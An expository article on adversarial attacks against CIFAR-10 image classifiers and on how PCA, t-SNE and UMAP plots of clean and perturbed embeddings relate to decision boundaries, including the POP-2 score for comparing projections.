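# Projecting the embeddings of adversarially perturbed images to study classifier decision boundaries

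## Embeddings, adversarial perturbations and two-dimensional projections

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. To do so, it turns the picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which researchers can plot as a point in two dimensions. *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs* (Steinberg and Munro, 2021) plots embeddings of images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The points form ten clusters, one for each class. Vehicles lie on one side and animals on the other, with airplanes and birds connecting the two groups. Black points plotted over the clusters represent airplane photographs whose pixel values the researchers changed so slightly that a person would take them for the originals. Many of these points lie outside the airplane cluster, in the region that connects it to the bird cluster.

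Researchers plot two-dimensional projections of embeddings to learn how a classifier groups its classes, where perturbed images move and where the predicted class changes. The points where the predicted class changes form the decision boundary, which researchers can look for in either image space or embedding space. The plot depends on the layer the embeddings come from, the perturbation method and the projection method, none of which can be identified from the plot alone.

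### From image to embedding to label

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers. The classifiers studied here are neural networks, which pass this list through a sequence of layers, each computing a new list from the previous one. An embedding is the list that the network computes for an image at a chosen layer. The usual choice is the penultimate layer, just before the one that computes the class scores, and "embedding" refers to the list at that layer unless another layer is named. In Steinberg and Munro's network, this embedding has 512 numbers, each an average the network takes over the whole image.

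From there to the label is a short step. For an embedding $h$, the final layer gives every class $c$ a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding plus a constant:

$$z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

The label is the class with the highest score. To express the scores (or logits) as probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which makes them positive and scales them to add up to one:

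$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 4.0 for airplane, 3.5 for bird and 0 for each of the other eight classes. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 57% for airplane and 35% for bird. If the airplane score falls by 0.3 and the bird score rises by 0.3, the label changes to bird, with a probability of 48% compared with 43% for airplane.

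The classifier computes the label from the embedding alone, so a perturbation can change the label only by changing the embedding. This makes the penultimate layer a good one to plot, since the classifier needs only one weighted sum per class to get from a point there to a label.

### Attacks that spend a fixed budget

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make the classifier err, and the changed image is called a perturbed image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that classifiers get adversarially perturbed images wrong far more often than images with random noise added, even when the noise is much larger than the perturbation.

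The attacker keeps the change small by setting a perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, which is the largest perturbation allowed under a chosen norm (a measure of size). The $L_\infty$ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single colour value. The $L_2$ norm is its ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common budget is $\epsilon = 8/255$ in $L_\infty$, which lets every colour value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

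A targeted attack aims at a wrong class that the attacker has picked in advance, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision, define an attack in general as making the network's output differ as much as possible from what it was before, within the budget. For an untargeted attack on an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the usual form is

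$$\max_{\delta} \; J(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $p$ names the norm and $J$ is the loss, the quantity that ordinary training makes small. With the standard cross-entropy loss, $J = -\log p_y$, so the loss grows as the probability of the correct class falls. The black airplanes in the opening picture come from an untargeted attack. Nothing in its computation pointed towards birds.

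An exact solution is usually out of reach for a deep network, so attacks approximate one with the gradient, which gives, for each colour value, the rate at which the loss rises when that value rises. (Computing it takes full access to the network.) Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest approximation, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

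$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

FGSM computes the gradient once and moves every colour value by the full $\epsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the success of this crude step by linearity. If a weighted sum has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by $\epsilon m n$. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph and $\epsilon = 3/255$, the increase is about 36 times the size of a typical weight, although each value changes by only roughly 1% of its range. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but on this account they are close enough for the argument to apply. In the best-known example, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation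 Models* (2025) reproduces, a perturbation with $\epsilon = 0.007$ changed a photograph's classification from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%.

Still, the gradient at the original image is a reliable guide only near that image. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps in place of one large one, and computed the gradient afresh at each. Their basic iterative method, BIM, starts from $x_0 = x$ and repeats

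$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big( x_t + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big) \Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The clipping returns any colour value that has drifted more than $\epsilon$ from the original to the nearest value the budget allows. Kurakin and colleagues compared the two methods on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. FGSM cut the classifier's accuracy by half even at the smallest budgets, but then achieved little more until $\epsilon$ passed 32 of the 255 steps. BIM produced the more damaging images at budgets below 48. Neither method guarantees an error, so some perturbed images keep their correct label.

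Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied nearly the same procedure under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). For an $L_\infty$ budget, a PGD step is the same as a BIM step, but they ran the attack repeatedly from random points within the budget. The final losses from 100,000 random starts around a single image were close together, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues took this as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients will rarely do much better than PGD.

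"Projected" in projected gradient descent refers to replacing an image outside the allowed set with the nearest allowed image, which still has 3,072 numbers. This step is unrelated to the projections used for plots, which reduce an embedding from 512 numbers to two.

### The smallest change that works

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. Their attack, CW for short, has no budget. It minimises the size of the perturbation together with a penalty for failure:

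$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The constraint keeps the result a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. The function $f$ drops to zero or below exactly when the attack has succeeded. Of the seven versions they tried, Carlini and Wagner settled on one that compares class scores. For a target class $t$ it is

$$f(x') = \max\Big( \max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa \Big)$$

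Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa = 0$ in their main experiments, so the penalty is the gap between the highest class score and the target class's score, and it is zero once the target's score matches the highest. With a larger $\kappa$, the attack would have to produce a more confident misclassification. Carlini and Wagner considered only targeted attacks, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* gives a general form of the objective that accepts any misclassification. The penalty is then the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. For the airplane image, which scores 4.0 for airplane and 3.5 for bird, the penalty starts at 0.5 and reaches zero when the two scores are equal.

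The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. If it is too low, the attack barely changes the image and fails, and if it is too high, the attack prioritizes changing the label and alters the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest $c$ that still succeeds. In their tests, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best one in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%. The $L_2$ attack typically runs 10 to 100 times slower than its predecessors.

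*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of more than 100 attack implementations, separates fixed-budget attacks, such as BIM, from minimum-norm attacks, such as CW. This difference matters more for plotting the results than any detail of the formulas. BIM maximises the loss, which keeps rising after the label has changed, so BIM continues until its steps run out. Kurakin and colleagues chose the number of steps so that a perturbed image could reach the edge of the budget. CW minimises the size of the perturbation, and any further change after the label has flipped only increases it. A BIM image therefore tends to end up well inside the wrong class, while a CW image tends to end up just past the decision boundary in image space.

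Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 3/255, Steinberg and Munro's budget for BIM, gives a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of 0.65. On their own CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner needed an average length of 0.33 to reach a randomly chosen wrong class and 0.17 to reach the easiest one. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ, and the 0.17 is low partly because it counts a change of zero for the roughly one-fifth of images that the network already got wrong. Steinberg and Munro's CW perturbations were so small that rounding the perturbed images to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary picture file essentially undid the attack. In one of their plots, the CW-perturbed airplanes gather just outside the airplane cluster.

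### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The same computations can also harden a classifier. Adversarial training means training a classifier on perturbed images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, weighting clean and perturbed images equally in the loss, and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues then gave the idea its general form:

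$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the untargeted attack. The outer minimisation adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to keep the average loss low under each image's worst perturbation within the budget. These worst perturbations are unknown in practice, so training runs PGD on each batch of images and uses the perturbations PGD finds instead.

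Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget. Cinà and colleagues treat it as a curve that starts at clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images, when the budget $\epsilon$ is 0 and falls as the budget grows. A measured value is best read as an upper limit, because a stronger attack may find errors that a weaker one missed. Cinà and colleagues also found that different implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results, and that some contain programming errors.

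Most researchers now report robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at the $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The most robust correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of perturbed ones; the averages are 87.49% and 53.44%. Bunzel also found that adversarially trained classifiers were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design.

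### From hundreds of dimensions to two

A projection maps points from many dimensions to two or three, and it cannot preserve every relation among them. In ten dimensions, for example, eleven points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a plane at most three can (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008, *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*). A projection method therefore has to favour some relations over others, and its objective defines which.

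Principal component analysis, or PCA, favours spread. It looks for the two perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most:

$$\max_{W^\top W = I} \; \operatorname{tr}\big( W^\top \Sigma \, W \big)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the covariances of the 512 numbers, which measure how they vary together, and the two columns of $W$ are the directions. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up the variance along them. The solution consists of the two eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ with the largest eigenvalues. Each coordinate in the plot is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, so PCA can place a new embedding with the same weights. Draganov and Dohn (2024), in *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction*, stress that a PCA plot supports precise statements about variance because its objective is simple. PCA does not guarantee that the plot will separate the classes.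 If airplanes and birds differ mainly along a direction in which the embeddings as a whole vary little, PCA discards that direction and the two classes overlap in the plot.

The method of van der Maaten and Hinton, t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding or t-SNE, favours neighbours. It centres a bell curve on each embedding $i$ and computes the probability that $i$ would pick embedding $j$ as its neighbour, which is high for close pairs and next to nothing for distant ones. The width of the curve adapts to the surroundings. The user sets a perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that count, with typical values from 5 to 50, and t-SNE narrows the curve in dense regions and widens it in sparse ones to match. Combining the probabilities for $i$ picking $j$ and $j$ picking $i$ gives one number $p_{ij}$ per pair. From the positions on the plane t-SNE computes a corresponding $q_{ij}$,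 and it shifts the points about to minimise the mismatch:

$$\min \; \sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

This sum, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Drawing two close embeddings far apart increases it a lot, whereas drawing two distant embeddings close together increases it only a little, so minimizing it prioritizes preserving local neighbourhoods. For $q_{ij}$, van der Maaten and Hinton replaced the bell curve with a Student t-distribution, whose heavier tails allow moderately distant embeddings to sit much farther apart on the plane. This leaves room for gaps between clusters.

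UMAP, short for uniform manifold approximation and projection, works from a graph. As McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, describe it, the method links each embedding to its $k$ nearest neighbours and gives every link a weight between 0 and 1. The link to the very nearest neighbour has weight 1, and the weights decay exponentially with the extra distance beyond that, at a rate that depends on how crowded the region is. Two points may weight their common link differently, say $r$ and $s$. UMAP merges these into $r + s - rs$, so that two weights of 0.5 become 0.75. With $\mu_{ij}$ for the merged weight and $\nu_{ij}$ for a similar closeness score computed from positions on the plane, the objective is a cross-entropy:

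$$\min \; \sum_{i<j} \left[ \mu_{ij} \log \frac{\mu_{ij}}{\nu_{ij}} + (1-\mu_{ij}) \log \frac{1-\mu_{ij}}{1-\nu_{ij}} \right]$$

The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart, to try to preserve the neighbour graph. A small $k$ keeps fine detail and a large one keeps the broad layout. The min-dist setting controls how tightly points may pack, and McInnes and colleagues regard it as "essentially aesthetic". They also suggest that UMAP arguably keeps more of the overall structure than t-SNE does. However, Draganov and Dohn point out that shortcuts in the software change the objective it optimises in practice, and they hold that a UMAP plot by itself supports few confident statements about the underlying data.

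McInnes and colleagues call the finished layout an embedding, a usage common in the literature, so "embedding" in a caption may mean a point's two plotted coordinates rather than the classifier's 512 numbers. None of the three formulas contains the weights $w_c$ of the classifier's final layer, so PCA, t-SNE and UMAP position the points without any information about where the label changes.

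## Three boundaries: among images, among embeddings and in the plot

The final layer only takes weighted sums, so the decision boundary among embeddings, where the label changes, consists of flat pieces with a simple equation determined by that layer's weights. The decision boundary among images has no simple equation. A line or gap between two groups of points in a plot may match neither boundary.

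### Flat pieces among embeddings

Classes $i$ and $j$ tie when $z_i = z_j$. Writing out both scores as weighted sums of the embedding $h$ gives

$$(w_i - w_j) \cdot h + b_i - b_j = 0$$

This equation describes a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a line in a plane. Class $i$ scores higher on one side and class $j$ on the other. Softmax doesn't move this boundary because it preserves the order of the scores.

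Ten classes have 45 such hyperplanes, one per pair. A point on one of them belongs to the decision boundary only if no third class scores higher than the tied pair (Yousefzadeh, 2022, *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*). If airplane and bird tie at 2.0 while ship scores 5.0, the label near that point is ship on both sides of the airplane–bird hyperplane.

The distance from an embedding to the hyperplane is

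$$d_{ij}(h) = \frac{\left| (w_i - w_j) \cdot h + b_i - b_j \right|}{\| w_i - w_j \|}$$

If $i$ is the predicted class, the margin among embeddings is the smallest of these distances over all other classes $j$. The numerator is the gap between the scores of $i$ and $j$. In the earlier example of 4.0 for airplane and 3.5 for bird, the gap is 0.5, so if $w_i - w_j$ has length 2, the bird hyperplane is 0.25 away. A class that scores lower than bird can still have a nearer hyperplane if its weights differ more from the airplane weights.

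A displacement shorter than the margin cannot change the label, whatever its direction. In many networks the numbers in the embedding cannot be negative, so the nearest point on the hyperplane may be one that the network never produces. Yousefzadeh therefore searches for the nearest non-negative point on the hyperplane. This problem is convex, so standard algorithms reliably find the true minimum, and the formula above gives a lower limit on the distance to that point.

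### The boundary among images

An image lies on the decision boundary among images if the network maps it to a point on the decision boundary among embeddings. Because the layers between image and embedding are nonlinear, a flat boundary among embeddings can correspond to a curved or disconnected one among images.

A toy network shows how a simple boundary among embeddings can be more complicated among images. Suppose an image has two pixels, $a$ and $b$, its embedding is the single number $h = |a - b|$, and the label changes at $h = 0.3$. The boundary is then one point among embeddings but two parallel lines among images, $a - b = 0.3$ and $a - b = -0.3$, with one class between the lines and the other on both outer sides. Taking the absolute value folds the space of images once. A deep network can fold it many times, which can make the boundary among images more intricate.

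The toy network also gives the images (0.2, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.8) the same embedding, 0.1. Real classifiers do this too, because a network that turns 3,072 numbers into 512 cannot give every image its own embedding. One point in a plot can therefore stand for many different images. Computing an image's embedding takes a single pass through the network, but finding an image with a given embedding requires a search. As Yousefzadeh explains, this search is generally not convex and may have many answers or get stuck.

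Distance from the decision boundary also differs between images and embeddings. Yousefzadeh studied a CIFAR-10 network with 64-number embeddings and found the boundaries arranged very differently in the two spaces. The embeddings of most test images lay far from the decision boundary and fairly close to the convex hull of the training embeddings, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. This was not the case for the images themselves. An embedding's distance from the boundary is thus no evidence that the image is also far from it, and an attacker's budget limits only how far the image moves.

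### What a flat picture can keep

How much of the decision boundary a plane can show depends on the number of classes.

The label depends only on which score is highest, and so only on the differences between scores. Each difference contains the embedding only in the product $(w_i - w_j) \cdot h$. Let $S$ be the span of the weight differences, meaning all the vectors that one can make by scaling them and adding them up. Any embedding splits into a part inside $S$ and a part perpendicular to it:

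$$h = h_S + h_\perp, \qquad (w_i - w_j) \cdot h = (w_i - w_j) \cdot h_S$$

The perpendicular part does not affect the label because its dot product with every weight difference is zero. Two embeddings with the same $h_S$ therefore get the same label, even if their perpendicular parts differ.

For $K$ classes, $S$ has at most $K - 1$ dimensions. The reason is that

$$w_i - w_j = (w_i - w_K) - (w_j - w_K)$$

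so the $K - 1$ differences from the last class are enough to build all the others. With ten classes and 512 numbers, at most nine dimensions matter for the label and at least 503 do not. PCA may well choose a direction that does not matter as an axis, if the embeddings vary a lot along it. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) describes such directions as "invisible to the classifier" and leaves them out when measuring how tightly the classes cluster.

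A linear plot shows every boundary among embeddings exactly if its plane contains all of $S$. For three classes, such a plane always exists because $S$ has at most two dimensions. Unless the three weight vectors lie on one line, the boundaries are then three rays from the point where all three scores tie.

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton introduced a plot of this kind in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019). They pick three classes, find the plane through the three weight vectors and project the embeddings of images from those classes onto it. *MaxSup* (2025) applies the same method to ImageNet, with 80 random images for each of three classes that are similar or that the network tends to confuse. When the network has more than three classes, the plane still shows correctly which of the chosen three scores highest, but not whether another class scores higher than all three.

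For ten classes, $S$ generally has nine dimensions, so no plane can contain it. A plot can be aligned with one weight difference so that the hyperplane for that pair appears as a straight line, but a point's position in the plot then doesn't determine most of the other 44 comparisons. If all ten weight vectors lay on a circle in a single plane, however, that plane would show ten wedges, one per class, with no loss of information. Training tends to produce a very different arrangement, as the next part explains.

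PCA can drop the axis that determines the predicted class. Suppose, for example, that embeddings have three numbers and vary most along axes 1 and 2, so PCA keeps these two, while the decision boundary is the plane $h_3 = 0$.

| Move among embeddings | Displacement | Move in the plot | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 0.5) to (4, 2, −0.5) | 1 | none | changes |
| (4, 2, 0.5) to (−4, 2, 0.5) | 8 | across the whole plot | stays the same |

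An attack that made the short move would succeed, but the plot would not show it. The long move is conspicuous in the plot but leaves the margin at 0.5. No line drawn on this plot could be the boundary, because every position stands for embeddings of both classes. If the points formed two groups, around 4 and −4 on the first axis, a reader might still mistake the gap between them for a boundary, although the groups could be two kinds of picture within one class, such as airplanes in the sky and airplanes on a runway.

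Something similar appears to happen with real embeddings. On Steinberg and Munro's PCA plane, only 29% of the points perturbed with FGSM had a nearest clean neighbour from the class the network predicted for them. For BIM, the figure was 41%.

Nonlinear methods such as t-SNE and UMAP start from distances in all dimensions, so they do not drop an axis outright. They would still tend to draw the first pair in the table close together, because a distance of 1 is small next to 8. They also place only the points they receive, so the blank areas have no labels and the plot shows no boundary. Decision maps fill the blank areas by assigning an embedding or image to every position, but Wang and Telea (2024) show in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* that the lines in these maps are only a cut through the true boundary.

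### Why clean classes form compact groups

If a plane loses so much, it may seem surprising that the ten classes of CIFAR-10 come out as ten neat clusters. Part of the explanation is neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained three types of network on seven image collections and kept going long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. Four things happened together:

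- The embeddings of each class gathered around their class mean, and the variation within classes shrank towards zero.
- The class means moved to equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between them that were as wide as possible. For ten classes the cosine of the angle is −1/9, which makes it about 96 degrees.
- The weight vector of each class came to point in the same direction as its class mean, measured from the centre.
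- The label came to agree with a simpler rule, which picks the class with the nearest mean.

Papyan and colleagues also proved that the last two follow from the first two if the final layer separates the classes with the largest possible margin. Between any two classes, the boundary among embeddings then lies halfway between the class means, at right angles to the line that joins them.

Tight clusters stay tight under any linear projection, which helps to explain the compact groups in plots. But ten means in this arrangement spread equally in all nine dimensions of $S$, so no plane can capture more than two-ninths (22%) of the variance between classes. If collapse were complete, there would be no other variance, and PCA's choice of plane within $S$ would be arbitrary.

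Complete collapse would also put all pairs of classes at the same distance, so a projection could not show that airplanes resemble birds more than frogs. The orderly layout of vehicles and animals in Steinberg and Munro's plots must come from differences that remain because collapse is incomplete.

The effect on training images varies in strength. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained simple fully connected networks for 300 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the ratio of within-class to between-class variation in the last hidden layer fell from 21.3 to 0.034. The effect is much weaker on harder tasks. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports a ratio of about 0.0001 for MNIST but above 1 for a reduced version of ImageNet.

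Ordinary training may also stop too early for collapse to appear. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tracked a similar ratio on two image and two text datasets and found no strong sign of collapse within the usual training length. Training more than three times as long did not bring the ratio close to zero. The networks had been pretrained on other data, unlike those of Papyan and colleagues, but this is a common way to build a classifier.

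Collapse mostly does not occur on test images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured it on training and test images for several networks and five datasets in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. In every case, the test embeddings kept a substantial spread, far more than the training embeddings. They also tried a weaker criterion, which lets a test embedding gather at any of the $K$ points, even one belonging to the wrong class. In their CIFAR-10 test, the embeddings did not meet this criterion either.

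Embeddings of training images can collapse with a training set of any size. If embeddings of test images did the same, each landing at the point of its correct class, a network trained on ten images would classify new ones as well as possible. There is therefore good reason not to expect full collapse on test images. Larger training sets do reduce the spread of the test embeddings, but it did not vanish when Hui and colleagues went from 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images.

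The nearest-mean rule does carry over to test images. Papyan and colleagues checked this using the class means of the training images, and the rule's disagreement with the network shrank towards zero as training went on. So test embeddings scatter, but mostly on the side of the boundary that the nearest mean suggests, which is enough to form recognisable groups in a plot. Steinberg and Munro plotted only the 9,276 of 10,000 test images that their network classified correctly, so their groups also look tidier than those of the full test set would.

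Compact groups are weak evidence about accuracy and even weaker evidence about the boundary among images. Müller and colleagues compared networks trained with and without label smoothing. With smoothing, a network is trained to give the correct class a probability of 91% and each of the other nine 1%, instead of 100% and zero. Smoothing made the CIFAR-10 clusters much tighter, but accuracy was 86.7% with it and 86.8% without.

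Hui and colleagues give a more extreme case. Layers added to any trained network can replace its embedding with a list containing a 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the rest. The new network gives every image the same label as the old one, so the boundary among images is identical, and any perturbed image that fools the old network also fools the new one. But the new embeddings occupy only $K$ points, which a plot would show as perfectly separated dots.

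### Moving a point and moving the boundary

An attack on a fixed model changes none of its weights, so the boundary among images and the boundary among embeddings both stay where they were. The attack replaces the image $x$ with $x + \delta$, which moves the embedding from $h(x)$ to $h(x + \delta)$. The label changes because the image and its embedding have each crossed the corresponding boundary. Plots of perturbed images can be misread as showing that the attack moved the boundary.

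In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained two networks on CIFAR-10 until the training embeddings had collapsed into clusters, then attacked the training images using PGD with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy fell from 100% to zero. The perturbed embeddings moved close to another class, rather than stopping just past the boundary or scattering at random. On average they pointed in nearly the same direction as that class's mean, though their lengths varied. Random noise of similar size hardly disturbed the clusters.

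The attack was untargeted, so its objective did not require the embedding to align with any particular wrong class. When Su and colleagues instead set the target for each class to the next class on the list, the attack succeeded every time, and the embeddings again ended up close to the direction of the target's mean. In a plot, these points would lie in or near the wrong class's group of clean points, and the boundary would not have moved.

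Moving the boundary requires changing the model, and the effect depends on which part changes. Hill and colleagues studied a method that retrains only the final layer on new data. The embeddings stay in place, but new weights $w_c$ and $b_c$ shift the hyperplanes between them, so some images get a different label. Retraining only the earlier layers moves the embeddings and leaves the hyperplanes fixed, which changes the boundary among images but not the boundary among embeddings.

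| Change | Embedding of a given clean image | Boundary among embeddings | Boundary among images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack an image | stays | stays | stays |
| Retrain the final layer only | stays | moves | moves |
| Retrain the earlier layers only | moves | stays | moves |
| Compute a new projection | stays | stays | stays |

The last row matters when comparing two plots, because a new t-SNE or UMAP layout can move every point even if the classifier hasn't changed. Adversarial training usually updates all layers together, so it can move the embeddings and both boundaries at once.

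## Plotting clean and perturbed embeddings together, and scoring the plot

Since these projections do not use the classifier's final layer, a perturbed image's point may not land among clean points of the class the network predicts for it. Steinberg and Munro measured how often it does land there. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger had plotted clean and perturbed handwritten digits together the year before, but Steinberg and Munro appear to have been the first to use a score to compare projection methods for such plots.

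### From test images to a plot

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a trained classifier and a layer. For the penultimate layer, this means detaching the final layer and keeping the numbers that would have gone into it, as the interactive article *Panda or Gibbon?* does with a 34-layer network.
2. Classify the test images and keep those that the network gets right, so that any later error comes from the attack.
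3. Attack each of these images and record the class that the network predicts for the result.
4. Run the clean and the perturbed images through the same network and store both sets of embeddings.
5. Project the embeddings to two dimensions.
6. Draw the clean points in one colour per class, then draw the perturbed points on top, usually for one original class at a time.

Steinberg and Munro trained an 18-layer network with about 11 million parameters on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. It classified 92.76% of the 10,000 test images correctly, which left 9,276 to attack. All three attacks were untargeted. FGSM, with a budget of 3/255, cut accuracy on these images to 17.2%. BIM, with ten steps of 1/255 within the same budget, cut it to 0.5%. CW, which minimised the $L_2$ norm, cut it to 0%. Steinberg and Munro left only the CW images unrounded, so the CW plots show images that an ordinary image file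 could not store.

They did not tune the attacks or the projections and mostly kept the software's default settings. Their results therefore compare the methods as a typical user would run them, which may not be how each method performs best.

### Joint fit or out-of-sample projection

In step 5, researchers can either pool the clean and perturbed embeddings and compute one projection from all of them (a joint fit), or fit the projection on the clean embeddings alone and then use it to place the perturbed ones (an out-of-sample projection).

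A two-dimensional PCA plot can hide the attack or hide differences between clean classes, depending on which embeddings PCA is fitted on. Suppose the clean embeddings have variances of 4, 3 and 1 along three uncorrelated axes, and an attack moves every embedding by 6 along the third. PCA fitted on the clean embeddings alone keeps axes 1 and 2, so each perturbed point lands exactly on its clean original. Adding the perturbed embeddings to the fit raises the variance along the third axis to 10 (1 within the groups plus $3^2$ between them), because the two groups are equal in size and their means are 6 apart. PCA then keeps axes 3 and 1, which makes the attack visible, but clean classes that differed mainly along axis 2 will overlap.

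In a joint UMAP fit, perturbed embeddings affect the layout through their links in the neighbour graph, which can connect them to clean embeddings or to each other. Half the points in Steinberg and Munro's joint fits were perturbed, because they had as many perturbed images as clean ones.

A separate joint fit for each attack also produces a new layout of the clean points. If FGSM points lie to the left of the ship cluster in one plot and BIM points lie to its right in another, the attacks may differ, or the layout may have flipped. Out-of-sample projection avoids this problem because the clean points stay fixed.

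Not every method offers this choice. With standard t-SNE, adding new points typically means running it again, as *InfoCIR* (2026), a paper on image retrieval, notes. Parametric UMAP instead trains a neural network, using UMAP's objective, to map embeddings to positions in the plane. The trained network can then place new embeddings.

### The POP-2 score

POP stands for "preserving output predictions", and the 2 is the number of dimensions. The algorithm takes the position and class of each clean point, and the position of each perturbed point with the class the network predicted for it.

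1. For each perturbed point, find the nearest clean point in the plane.
2. Count a match if the clean point's class is the one that the network predicted for the perturbed image.
3. Divide the number of matches by the number of perturbed points.

As a formula, with $u'_i$ for the position of perturbed image $i$, $\hat{y}'_i$ for its predicted class, and $u_j$ and $y_j$ for the position and class of clean image $j$:

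$$\text{POP-2} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, y_{\nu(i)} = \hat{y}'_i \,\big], \qquad \nu(i) = \arg\min_j \| u'_i - u_j \|$$

Steinberg and Munro scored the plot against the predicted class because the network computes that class directly from the penultimate layer. They reasoned that a good plot of the layer should preserve the predicted class.

If perturbed points landed at random among ten classes of equal size, about 10% would match. If every perturbed point landed exactly on its clean original, only the failed attacks would match, which would give 0.172 for FGSM, 0.005 for BIM and zero for CW. (As written, the algorithm counts all perturbed images, including those that keep their correct label.) The actual averages were:

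| Projection | Fit | FGSM | BIM | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP | joint | 0.862 | 0.995 | 0.347 |
| Parametric UMAP | joint | 0.859 | 0.990 | 0.337 |
| t-SNE | joint | 0.855 | 0.995 | 0.214 |
| Parametric UMAP | out of sample | 0.819 | 0.977 | 0.263 |
| PCA | joint | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.197 |
| PCA | out of sample | 0.289 | 0.377 | 0.206 |
| UMAP | out of sample | 0.159 | 0.138 | 0.120 |

Each score is an average over 100 runs with different random seeds. The standard deviations were below 0.02, except for out-of-sample UMAP, where they reached 0.04. However, the seeds changed only the projection, and all the scores come from one network and one set of perturbed images. The small spread therefore does not measure how much the scores would change with another classifier.

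For FGSM and BIM, the joint fits of UMAP, parametric UMAP and t-SNE score within one percentage point of each other and far higher than PCA. PCA's lower score is consistent with the fact that no plane can contain all nine dimensions that matter for the label. But part of the gap may come from overlap between the clean classes in the plot, since a perturbed point can land in the right region and still have a nearest neighbour from another class. Scoring the clean points in the same way would show how much this overlap contributes. *DeepView* (2019), an earlier method for plotting classifiers, included a similar check, using five neighbours and the network's own labels.

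BIM scored higher than FGSM in every row except the last. Steinberg and Munro found this interesting because the two attacks are closely related. A plausible reason is that BIM tends to move embeddings well into the new class, whereas the single FGSM step leaves more of them near a boundary.

Parametric UMAP allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of fit. The joint fit scored higher by 4 percentage points for FGSM, 1 for BIM and 7 for CW, so keeping the clean layout fixed lowers the score only slightly for FGSM and BIM.

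### The collapse of out-of-sample UMAP

By contrast, ordinary UMAP's BIM score dropped from 0.995 in the joint fit to 0.138 out of sample, which is close to chance. Steinberg and Munro concluded that out-of-sample UMAP was particularly unsuitable for this task.

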